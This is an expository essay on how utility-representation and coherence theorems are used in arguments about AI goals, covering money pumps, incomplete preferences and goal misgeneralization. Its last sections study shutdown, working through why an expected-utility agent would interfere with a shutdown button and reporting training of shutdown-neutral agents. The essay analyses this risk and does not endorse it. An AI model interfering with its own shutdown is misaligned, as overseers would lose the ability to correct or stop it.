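# Existence and Representation Theorems in Arguments About AI Goals

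## What an existence theorem says and what an argument about goals needs

An existence theorem is a proof that at least one object of some kind exists. The proof need not show how to find the object or how common such objects are. A representation theorem is an existence theorem about agents. It shows that if an agent's choices or preferences satisfy certain conditions, one can describe the agent as maximizing some quantity. Economists and philosophers developed these results to study human choice. Researchers and commentators now also use them to raise or calm alarm about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will want.

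Some arguments about AI goals start from a theorem that some utility function fits an agent's choices, some reward function fits its behavior, or some setting of a neural network's weights computes a given function. They end with a forecast, such as that the system will pursue a goal regardless of the consequences, or that it will have no goals worth worrying about. The theorem is usually sound, but the forecast also depends on several claims that the person making the argument often leaves unstated.

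### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example that illustrates all the terms. A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with a block of cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

The mouse is the agent, the thing that acts. A state is how things are at one moment, which here means where the mouse and the cheese are. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Step toward the cheese", "always step left" and "step toward the cheese with probability 0.8" are all policies. A history is the full sequence of states and actions. For example, the cheese is on the left, the mouse steps left, and then the mouse has the cheese.

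A reward function assigns numbers to situations and actions, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the rewards add up over a longer run. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes or to whole histories, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. The two hardly differ when there is only one step. With ten steps, it starts to matter whether the utility function covers outcomes or histories. A utility function over final states must rate a mouse that walks straight to the cheese the same as one that first turns two circles, but a utility function over histories can rate either one higher.

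Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If cheese has a utility of +1 and no cheese has a utility of −1, the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The expected utility is 1 for the mouse that always heads for the cheese and 0 for the mouse that always steps left.

Goal-directedness is narrower than maximizing some utility function. It means reliably steering toward certain outcomes even when circumstances change. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes it as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

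### Putting numbers on a ranking

The simplest representation theorem concerns a finite list of options. A utility function represents an agent's preferences over those options when it gives higher numbers to better options and equal numbers to tied ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options, ties allowed, and transitive if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C.

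Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries. In *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, the economist Mark Dean's proof assigns numbers to the options one at a time, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the apple already has 3 and the cherry 1, the banana gets the midpoint, 2. A new option that ties with an old one gets the same number, one that ranks above all the others gets the highest number plus one, and one that ranks below all the others gets the lowest minus one. Transitivity ensures that every option ranked above the new one already has a higher number than every option ranked below it, so there is always a gap between them. No numbers can represent a cycle (apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, cherries over apples), because the apple's number would have to be larger than itself.

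So the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent the ranking, and so do 100, 2, 1. The ranking gives only the order of the snacks, so the 100 is not evidence of a strong preference for apples. Dean proves that two utility functions represent the same choices exactly when some strictly increasing transformation turns one into the other. We can therefore use data of this kind to test whether a person's choices fit utility maximization, but not whether one snack has twice the utility of another, because some of the functions that fit make that true and others make it false.

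Averaging numbers that only record a ranking can mislead. Suppose a person can have a banana for certain or a coin flip between an apple and a cherry. If the apple, banana and cherry are numbered 3, 2 and 1, the coin flip averages 2 and ties with the banana. If they are numbered 100, 2 and 1, the ranking is the same, but the coin flip averages 50.5 and comes out ahead of the banana. The ranking of the fruits therefore doesn't determine which option the person prefers. Getting numbers whose gaps mean something also requires preferences over gambles, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem adds.

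Completeness also deserves some suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if preferences are just what an agent chooses, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. A program that must print "A" or "B" satisfies completeness in the first sense whatever goes on inside it, but this is not evidence that it satisfies completeness in the second.

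### "For every" and "there is"

If for every lock there is a key that opens it, it does not follow that there is a key that opens every lock. The two claims use the same quantifiers, "for every" and "there is", in a different order, and much of the trouble with arguments about AI goals comes from confusing claims that differ in this way.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, contains a clear instance of the weaker form. For any history of behavior an agent exhibits, there is a utility function it could have that rates that history above all others. Forecasting what an AI will do requires the stronger form, that there is one utility function the system pursues in every situation, including those nobody has yet observed.

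A mouse that always steps left seems to want cheese on Monday, when the cheese is on the left, and to avoid it on Tuesday, when the cheese is on the right. A different utility function over cheese fits its behavior each day. The only one that fits both days is total indifference to cheese, which fits any behavior.

Reversing the quantifiers is still not quite enough. If the utility function can refer to the mouse's own steps, it can assign 1 to every history in which the mouse steps left and 0 to the rest. That one function fits the mouse's behavior every day, but it only restates the policy. A claim about goals therefore needs a restriction on which utility functions count, chosen before anyone looks at the behavior.

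MacDermott and colleagues build such a restriction into a measurement. They calculate how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function, with some degree of competence, than by guessing uniformly at random. For one choice between two actions, the score runs from 0 to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). With respect to cheese, the mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the 80% mouse scores 0.19, and the always-left mouse scores 0. But the always-left mouse scores the full 0.69 with respect to its own steps. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy looks maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. To prevent this, they leave the actions out of the variables that the utility function may depend on. They also mention the option of penalizing complicated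 utility functions.

### How training settles on one network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. A procedure called gradient descent then changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, and the right output for input 2 is 6. When the weight is 1, the output is 2 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. A small step of gradient descent raises the weight to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 5.76. A second step raises the weight to 2.28 and lowers the loss to about 2.1, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3.

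Real networks have up to trillions of weights, and with that many, the training examples no longer determine a unique setting. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, stresses that a large network has an astronomical number of settings that fit the training examples perfectly but disagree wildly on other inputs. Levine's standard example is a video-game agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, which looked the same as going for the coin until researchers moved the coin.

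A network with only two weights can show the same problem. The first weight multiplies a signal that the coin is to the right, and the second multiplies a signal that the end of the level is to the right. The sum of the two products is the network's output, which is how strongly it tends to move right. In training, both signals always equal 1 and the desired output is 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 have zero loss. Weights of 1 and 0 make the network follow the coin, and weights of 0 and 1 make it follow the end of the level. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts here, so if they start at 0 and 0 they end at 0.5 and 0.5, and if they start at 0.8 and 0 they end at 0.9 and 0.1. If the coin is then on the left, the first signal is 0, and the first network's output is 0.5 while the second's is only 0.1. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, and they differ only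 because they started from different weights. Researchers use the term "inductive bias" for a training procedure's tendency to find some of the functions that fit the data rather than others.

Expressivity concerns which functions some setting of the weights can compute, while learnability concerns which functions a given training procedure finds from realistic data. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) separates the two by their quantifiers. A target is expressible in a class of functions if some function in the class agrees with it on every input. Learnability, in one standard definition, requires a single algorithm that, for every target in the class, every distribution of examples and every error tolerance, finds a function within that tolerance with high probability from a manageable number of examples. Enlarging the class makes expressibility easier to satisfy but can make learning harder,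 because more functions agree on the examples seen and differ on other inputs. If the class is unrestricted, it contains a correct function even for problems that no computer can solve, so knowing that a target is expressible tells us nothing about it.

Notebooks' *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024) lists eight claims, from "the function exists in the class", through "some algorithm converges on it" and "some tractable algorithm converges on it", to the claim that gradient descent in particular converges on it. Universal approximation theorems, which guarantee that a wide enough network can come close to any reasonable function, correspond to the second claim.

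### Five questions between a theorem and a forecast

Anyone who argues from an existence theorem to a forecast has to answer five questions, and answering one well does not answer the next.

1. Does the result rule anything out? A theorem compatible with every possible behavior gives no reason to expect one behavior over another.
2. Is the represented object unique? If many functions fit the same data, a forecast that relies on one of them relies on something the data never settled. Identifiability is the name for whether the data do settle it, up to differences that do not matter.
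3. Does anything inside the system correspond to it? Two systems can make the same choices by different means and part ways when conditions change.
4. Would training find it? A network may be possible without being a likely result of gradient descent.
5. Does it predict new behavior? A function can summarize old choices perfectly and still fail on the next one.

Uniqueness is harder to establish than the fruit example suggests, because an agent acts on beliefs as well as goals. Levine notes that the same behavior is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. A mouse that walks to the cheese may want cheese and perceive it correctly, or it may dislike cheese and systematically mistake left for right. The two mice would move identically until someone corrected the second one's mistake.

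Even a unique answer does not settle what is inside the agent. Levine describes a theorem by the researchers Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, in which an agent that performs well enough across a wide family of changes to its environment reveals a causal model of that environment. The result is strong, but Levine adds that it leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. A similar point applies to human choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the utilities derived from a person's preferences need not match the person's actual desires, although the best explanation of such orderly preferences may well be that they do. That inference is reasonable, but it does not follow from the representation theorem used to derive the utilities.

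Some of the clearest warnings about training come from the papers that prove the theorems. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that certain networks can produce shapes with any desired numbers of holes, but cautions that gradient descent may not consistently reach such networks. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) proves its theorem by constructing weights that carry out a set of if-then rules, and also reports training results. Gradient descent on synthetic examples ended up far from those weights, yet the resulting networks could be quite accurate on inputs unlike the training data. Training had evidently found some other solution, so a prediction of the network's internal workings based on the proof's construction would have been wrong, even where the network gave the right answers.

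Theorems about what networks cannot learn need the same care. A parity function checks whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string is odd. Small networks can compute every parity function, but *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, cannot learn the whole class in a reasonable number of steps. This is also an existence result, since it means only that gradient descent fails on at least one target in the class. Most targets may still be easy to learn, so the theorem does not show that networks cannot learn what people want them to learn.

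MacDermott and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict how it will behave. They suggest that changing the conditions could separate true goals from spurious ones, which fit only the conditions in which they were measured. "Reach the coin" was spurious in this sense, and no amount of further testing with the coin at the right-hand end would have exposed it.

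A theorem can be true and useful even when an argument built on it fails. The result about holes, for example, can serve as a lower bound on how large a network must be for a task. Sometimes a theorem also predicts the results of training well. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) gives an exact arithmetic condition for when a special kind of network can represent a task, and proves that when the condition fails, the loss can never drop below a fixed floor. Of 585 training runs, the 510 that the theorem ruled out all failed, as they had to, because no solution existed. For the other 75, the theorem guaranteed only that a solution existed, so these runs tested whether training would find it. Training did so in 74 of them, and in the last one after running for longer.

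## Coherence theorems and the claim that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

The best-known argument about AI goals that relies on a representation theorem starts with preferences over gambles. A ranking of fruits doesn't determine whether a person would rather have a banana for certain or a coin flip between an apple and a cherry. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over gambles satisfy four conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number, weighted by probability. Several AI researchers have since argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy these conditions, because an agent that violates them will sometimes needlessly give up things it values.

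### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed banana is a lottery with one outcome. The four conditions, which decision theorists call axioms, concern an agent's preferences over lotteries. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are also needed to rank options that don't involve chance. The other two apply only to gambles.

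1. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after the same chance of some third lottery Z is mixed into both.
2. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

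The axioms do rule out some preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes someone who prefers a sure $1 million to a 50% chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This person violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but would not accept even the smallest risk of death to get the second, violates continuity.

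The proof assigns a utility to each outcome by finding a gamble that the person considers equally good. If a person likes apples best, bananas second and cherries least, the proof gives the apple a utility of 1 and the cherry a utility of 0, then compares the banana with gambles between an apple and a cherry. The person prefers the gamble when the chance of an apple is high and the banana when it is low. At the probability where the preference switches, continuity rules out a strict preference either way, and completeness then implies that the person is indifferent. If the switch comes at a 70% chance of an apple, the banana's utility is 0.7. If the person could not compare the banana with any gamble between 60% and 80%, this method would not give the banana a utility.

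Independence ensures that a higher chance of an apple is always better. Together with the other axioms, it also ensures that the person can replace a banana inside a larger gamble with its 70% equivalent without making the gamble better or worse. Suppose the choice is between a coin flip for a banana or a cherry, and a gamble with a 40% chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry. Replacing the banana turns the coin flip into a 35% chance of an apple, so the person prefers the other gamble, which also has the higher expected utility (0.4 rather than 0.35). In the original choice, the person prefers the banana, since its utility is 0.7 and a coin flip between an apple and a cherry has an expected utility of 0.5.

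The choice of 1 and 0 for the endpoints was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes no preferences, so 20, 17 and 10 would do as well as 1, 0.7 and 0. Any other change would misrepresent some preference. Squaring the utilities, for example, gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the ranking of the fruits but wrongly puts the coin flip ahead of the banana. The theorem therefore makes the utilities unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. The gap between cherry and banana is seven thirds of the gap between banana and apple on every scale that fits.

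### A money pump, with amounts

One traditional argument for having preferences that satisfy the axioms is that a trader could exploit a person whose preferences did not. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige means only a slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A, because C pays much more.

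The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

A candidate who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this loss. Accepting the second swap would lead to accepting the third and ending up with A at a cost of $60, which is worse than stopping at C. So the candidate buys C for $20 and stops. But Gustafsson describes another version that exploits even candidates who think ahead. The dean announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the meeting. The first is to pay $20 and keep A, the second is to swap A for B at no charge, and the third is to swap A for C at no charge. A candidate who refuses all three keeps A for free.

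The candidate reasons backward from the third offer, where they would take C because they prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus $20 and B, and they prefer A to B by more than $20. So, knowing all the offers in advance, they pay $20 for a contract they could have kept for free.

### The argument about AI

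The coherence argument applies this reasoning to machines. A dominated strategy is a plan that some available alternative beats in at least one respect the agent cares about and matches in all others. Paying for contract A when it was free is an example. The argument runs as follows.

1. There are theorems showing that unless some utility function represents an agent as maximizing expected utility, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
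2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximizing expected utility.

People who make the argument often add that such systems are likely to seek resources and resist shutdown. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) claimed that expected utility can always represent a system's preferences "unless the system has 'vulnerabilities' which cause it to lose resources without benefit". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019) described a family of theorems pointing to the same conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody can view your behavior as consistent with expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot".

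Both passages appear in a list of mistakes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT. Thornley objects to the first premise. Many people had doubted the rest of the argument, but Thornley looked up the theorems its defenders cite and found that none of them supports the premise.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms and derives a utility function from them. It contains nothing about trades, losses or dominated strategies, so it gives an agent that violates the axioms no reason to change its preferences. Savage's theorem has the same form, but it derives both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences, while von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given.

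Dutch book arguments concern losses, but they constrain beliefs. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, so it spends $1.20 and gets back $1. A bookmaker can guarantee such a loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A similar result covers how an agent updates its beliefs on new evidence. An agent could satisfy both constraints and still have cyclic preferences over jobs. Cox's theorem, which involves neither preferences nor losses, shows that degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities.

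The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose an agent must pick a policy before it learns the weather. One policy yields a utility of 10 in rain and 2 in sun, another yields 2 in rain and 10 in sun, and a third yields 5 either way. The third is dominated, because tossing a coin between the first two yields 6 on average in any weather. It is also never the best choice for an expected utility maximizer, since one of the first two averages at least 6 whatever the probability of rain. If the third policy yielded 7 either way, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for an agent that thinks rain is 50% likely. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances.

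But the example assumed utilities from the start, and the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences over the results of their actions are already complete and transitive. Its proof treats each policy as a list of numbers, one for each circumstance, and incomplete preferences do not provide those numbers.

So Thornley is right about the first premise as stated. Levine's 2026 survey still mislabels the von Neumann-Morgenstern result as a "coherence theorem". One commenter on Thornley's post replied that the dispute was over a word, since all these theorems are plainly relevant to coherence in some sense. That may be so, but the argument still needs a result showing that an agent that avoids losses must satisfy the axioms, and a looser definition doesn't provide one. Money-pump arguments are the obvious candidate, but they rest on substantive assumptions of their own, and Thornley thinks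 one of these is probably false.

### An egg and a wedding album

The weak point is completeness. An agent with no preference between two things may be indifferent, in which case any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Or the agent may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out and which small improvements do not close. For example, a person may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still be unable to when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

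Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg with a dollar less. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it cannot rank B against either of them. Suppose it holds A, and a trader offers to swap A for B and then B for A-minus. The agent has no preference against either swap. If it accepts both, it loses a dollar for nothing, even if it knew about both offers in advance.

But its preferences don't require it to accept both trades. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it previously turned down. After trading A for B, it will refuse A-minus and keep B. It has lost nothing by its own standards, and it still cannot rank A against B. An agent that had never held A could take A-minus over B without breaking the policy.

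Thornley proves that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and C, which is worse than B. The policy forbids B, and taking C instead would go against the agent's preferences. But by transitivity C is also worse than A, so an agent that thinks ahead would have kept A to avoid this choice.

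John Wentworth had earlier suggested a rule of this kind, under which agents with incomplete preferences trade only when offered something they strictly prefer. An agent following this rule keeps its dollar in the example above. But if the trader offers B for A and then an improved A for B, the agent refuses the first swap and misses the improvement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Petersen (2023) with a formal rule for sequences of choices that makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps.

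### Do money pumps and the complete class theorem suffice together?

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the missing premises were easy to supply. His argument for transitivity was that if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a penny a swap forever. His argument for completeness was that if an agent cannot compare two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, and an agent with no preference should not object. He claimed that these arguments, together with the complete class theorem, amount to a coherence theorem.

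Thornley had already answered the part about completeness, because an agent that follows the policy does object to some of those swaps. On transitivity, Thornley answered that the penny pump rules out only cycles. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C violates transitivity, which requires it to prefer A to C, yet it has no cycle for the trader to exploit.

Other readers tried to repair the argument. One considered an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting from C, the agent pays a dollar for B and another for A, then accepts a dollar to go back to C, leaving the trader a dollar ahead. Thornley agreed that this works for indifference but said it does not work for a gap. Another reader then proposed letting the agent choose between A and C. If it picks C, it will pay a penny for B and another for A, when it could have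 had A for free. Thornley replied that an agent that thinks ahead will see that choosing C means getting A minus two pennies, and so will choose A.

Yudkowsky also asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, does not maximize expected utility, and does not lose out. Without one, he suggested, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which never loses out by its own standards because it has no preferences. Thornley replied by imagining an arbitrarily powerful agent with the preferences over A, A-minus and B described above. This answers the question about theorems but gives little idea of how such an agent would be. Another commenter objected that an agent with one gap would hardly differ from an expected utility maximizer. Thornley agreed, but added that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that an agent with many gaps may behave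 quite differently.

In the same exchange, Thornley conceded that people trying to build the most powerful agent they can, with a poor understanding of it, may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximizer. Thornley rejects the claim that theorems and money pumps would later push a powerful agent with incomplete preferences into maximizing expected utility.

### A pump that forces the loss

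Gustafsson offers the strongest defense of completeness. The money pump with the egg and the album allows a loss but doesn't force one, and Gustafsson agrees that it would be a poor way to exploit someone, since the exploiter may end up only trading an album for an egg. But an agent that accepts both swaps has still done something irrational, and Gustafsson asks at which step it did so.

Gustafsson argues that the second swap was not the mistake. By then the agent has already given up the egg at full value, which is a sunk cost. Only the options still open should guide the choice, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, and the agent does not prefer either of them to the other. If an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, the mistake was the first swap. It is a mistake even if the second swap never follows, because the rationality of a choice should not depend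 on what the agent in fact does later. So a rational agent with gaps in its preferences must be cautious and should not give up A for a later choice between B and A-minus.

Gustafsson uses that requirement to build a money pump that forces the loss. In the egg and album example, an agent holding the egg faces four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
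3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps the egg for free. Suppose that it cannot rank the egg against the album, even when one of them costs a dollar or two. It might then accept or refuse the last offer, so refusing the third risks getting the album at a cost of $1, with no prospect of anything it prefers to the free album. If it is cautious, it therefore takes the free album at the third offer. This makes the second offer a choice between the egg at a cost of $2 and the free album, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks getting the egg at a cost of $2, with no prospect of anything it prefers to the egg at a cost of $1. So the cautious agent accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for free.

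Thornley's policy also protects an agent from this pump. An agent that refuses to pay $1 for the egg will not then pay $2 for it, and an agent that refuses the free album will not then pay $1 for it. The agent ends up with the egg or the album and has paid nothing. However, it gives up separability, because its choices depend on what it turned down earlier. Gustafsson considers several ways in which an agent might stick to a plan like this and argues that none of them is a plausible answer to money pumps. One objection is that following a plan against one's present preference is irrational, but an agent with a gap can follow Thornley's policy without doing that. The objection about sunk costs applies more directly to the policy.

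This dispute about rationality is hard to settle, but the coherence argument depends on the prediction that advanced AI systems will in fact ignore the options they turned down. Nothing stops a developer from building a system that remembers them. Gustafsson also counts preferences as irrational if they lead to a forced loss in any possible situation, however unlikely, whereas someone predicting what AI systems will be like has to ask whether that situation will ever come up.

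Completeness matters all the more because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theorem needs all assume it. The argument against cyclic preferences doesn't assume completeness, so if the defense of completeness fails, there is still a good case that capable agents will avoid such preferences. But that conclusion is much weaker than the claim that they will maximize expected utility.

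### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) finds different faults with the same argument. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when preferences are dispositions to choose and the aim is to model an AI's behavior. But nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. This behavior may look odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss. An AI that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people might behave this way.

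Bales also doubts the second premise. Companies face intense competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles much or because voting has advantages that outweigh its disadvantages.

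Immunity to money pumps is less useful than it looks. To run a money pump, someone must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and control the goods in question. Someone who can do all that can usually also lie, threaten or trade on better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect the agent against those tactics. Effort spent making an AI's preferences satisfy the axioms could also go toward improving, say, its understanding of financial markets. Maximizing expected utility over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, although approximations may not be. And an AI with cyclic preferences that designs its own successor may have reason to keep the cycle. If it prefers C to A and builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will spend resources on getting A, which is a waste by the first AI's standards.

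Bales concedes that the examples of boards and governments are only suggestive, since a group of people is not much like a single trained system. The cost-benefit argument is stronger. It still allows a weaker conclusion, which Bales accepts, that competition and training will push AI systems some way toward expected utility maximization, mostly in situations they often encounter and where someone could realistically exploit them. Even that would tell us little without further assumptions about the utility function, because any behavior fits some utility function.

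### Why completeness matters for shutdown

The dispute matters in practice because many researchers would like AI systems that do their work well but neither prevent nor cause their own shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem by Thornley about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions about its preferences and how it plans, such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press.

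Suppose that continuing to run has a utility of 10 and shutdown a utility of 4, and that someone will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.1 if the agent interferes. Leaving it alone has an expected utility of 7, and interfering has an expected utility of 9.4. If the agent's preferences are complete, only exact indifference between running and shutting down would remove the incentive to interfere, and the agent would lose that indifference if it could gain slightly more utility by running a little longer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarizes a second result of Thornley's, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other.

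Preferential gaps are not fragile in this way, so Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. For example, a coin-collecting agent might prefer a five-step history with three coins to a five-step history with two, but be unable to rank either against a two-step history with one coin, as with the egg and the album. Such an agent has a reason to collect coins efficiently however long it runs, but no reason to run longer. If avoiding losses required complete preferences, a capable agent of this kind would be under pressure to give up its preferential gaps, which are what make it safe.

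Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. They scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each possible game length. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90/10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. They scored usefulness as the share of coins the agent collected out of those available in a game of the length it chose. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

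Thorstad thinks this sacrifices too much. A neutral agent splits its runs evenly between two steps and five steps, however many coins the longer run offers. If the short run yields 1 coin and the long run yields 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 coins per run, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

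Thorstad is also unconvinced that incomplete preferences are needed. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to not eating it, and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI could generally prefer running to shutting down, but prefer shutting down once someone asks. One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, as long as the results are the same. An agent that cares about respecting requests would violate that assumption while keeping its preferences complete. Even an agent that satisfies the assumption might take an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be disastrous. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with the button, but the theorem does not establish this.

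Benavoli and colleagues instead relax continuity, the axiom for which neither Gustafsson nor Bales could find a true money pump. They give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the agent's other tasks, so no gain on a task, however large, can justify ignoring it. The near money pump still shows that such an agent, if its priorities extend to risks, would sacrifice any amount of useful work to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of disobeying.

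## Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Even if the defenders of completeness are right, the conclusion of the coherence argument is only that some utility function represents an advanced AI system as maximizing expected utility. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that such a function exists for every agent, including a robot that only twitches. If so, the conclusion is true of every possible system and gives no reason to expect that an AI will gather resources, resist shutdown or do anything else in particular.

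### A robot that only twitches

Shah's construction starts from an agent's full policy, which gives its action after any history. The utility function assigns 1 point to each action the policy would take at that moment and 0 to any other. For example, a robot whose motors follow the randomly generated list "left, left, right" earns 3 points. Twitching left three times would earn 2, and "right, right, left" would earn 0. No sequence scores higher than the robot's own, so the robot maximizes this utility function. The same construction works for another of Shah's examples, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A".

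Adding up points step by step can go wrong if some histories last longer than others. Suppose the robot's battery dies after three steps, but the robot could spend the first step plugging itself in and then twitch on schedule for ten more. That would earn 10 points, more than its actual behavior earns. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction raised this problem in the comments and proposed giving the agent no more points after it first departs from the policy. A simpler fix is to assign 1 to every complete history in which the robot follows its actual policy throughout, and 0 to the rest. This also works when chance is involved. An agent that keeps to its policy gets 1 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. If the agent tosses coins to decide, the function can assign 1 whichever way they land.

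One commenter worried that a robot trying to twitch might seize resources to keep going. A capable planner programmed to maximize the step-by-step total might well seize resources, such as the charger. But the robot in the example is only a list of random numbers driving some motors, and it stops if it breaks down. Shah replied that it isn't trying to maximize anything.

### Why no observed behavior counts as incoherent

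The same argument applies to every money pump. A job candidate who pays $60 to swap their way around three contracts and back to the first one looks irrational, but their behavior maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history with exactly those swaps and 0 to all others. Grace compares this to a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and back. The traveler ends up at home with less money, but nobody considers the trip a money pump.

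Watching an agent for longer can't rule out that it maximizes some utility function, because the observer still sees only one history. A ranking that puts that history first and ties all the others is complete and transitive. The observer never sees the agent choose between gambles over whole histories, so the observed behavior can't violate independence or continuity either.

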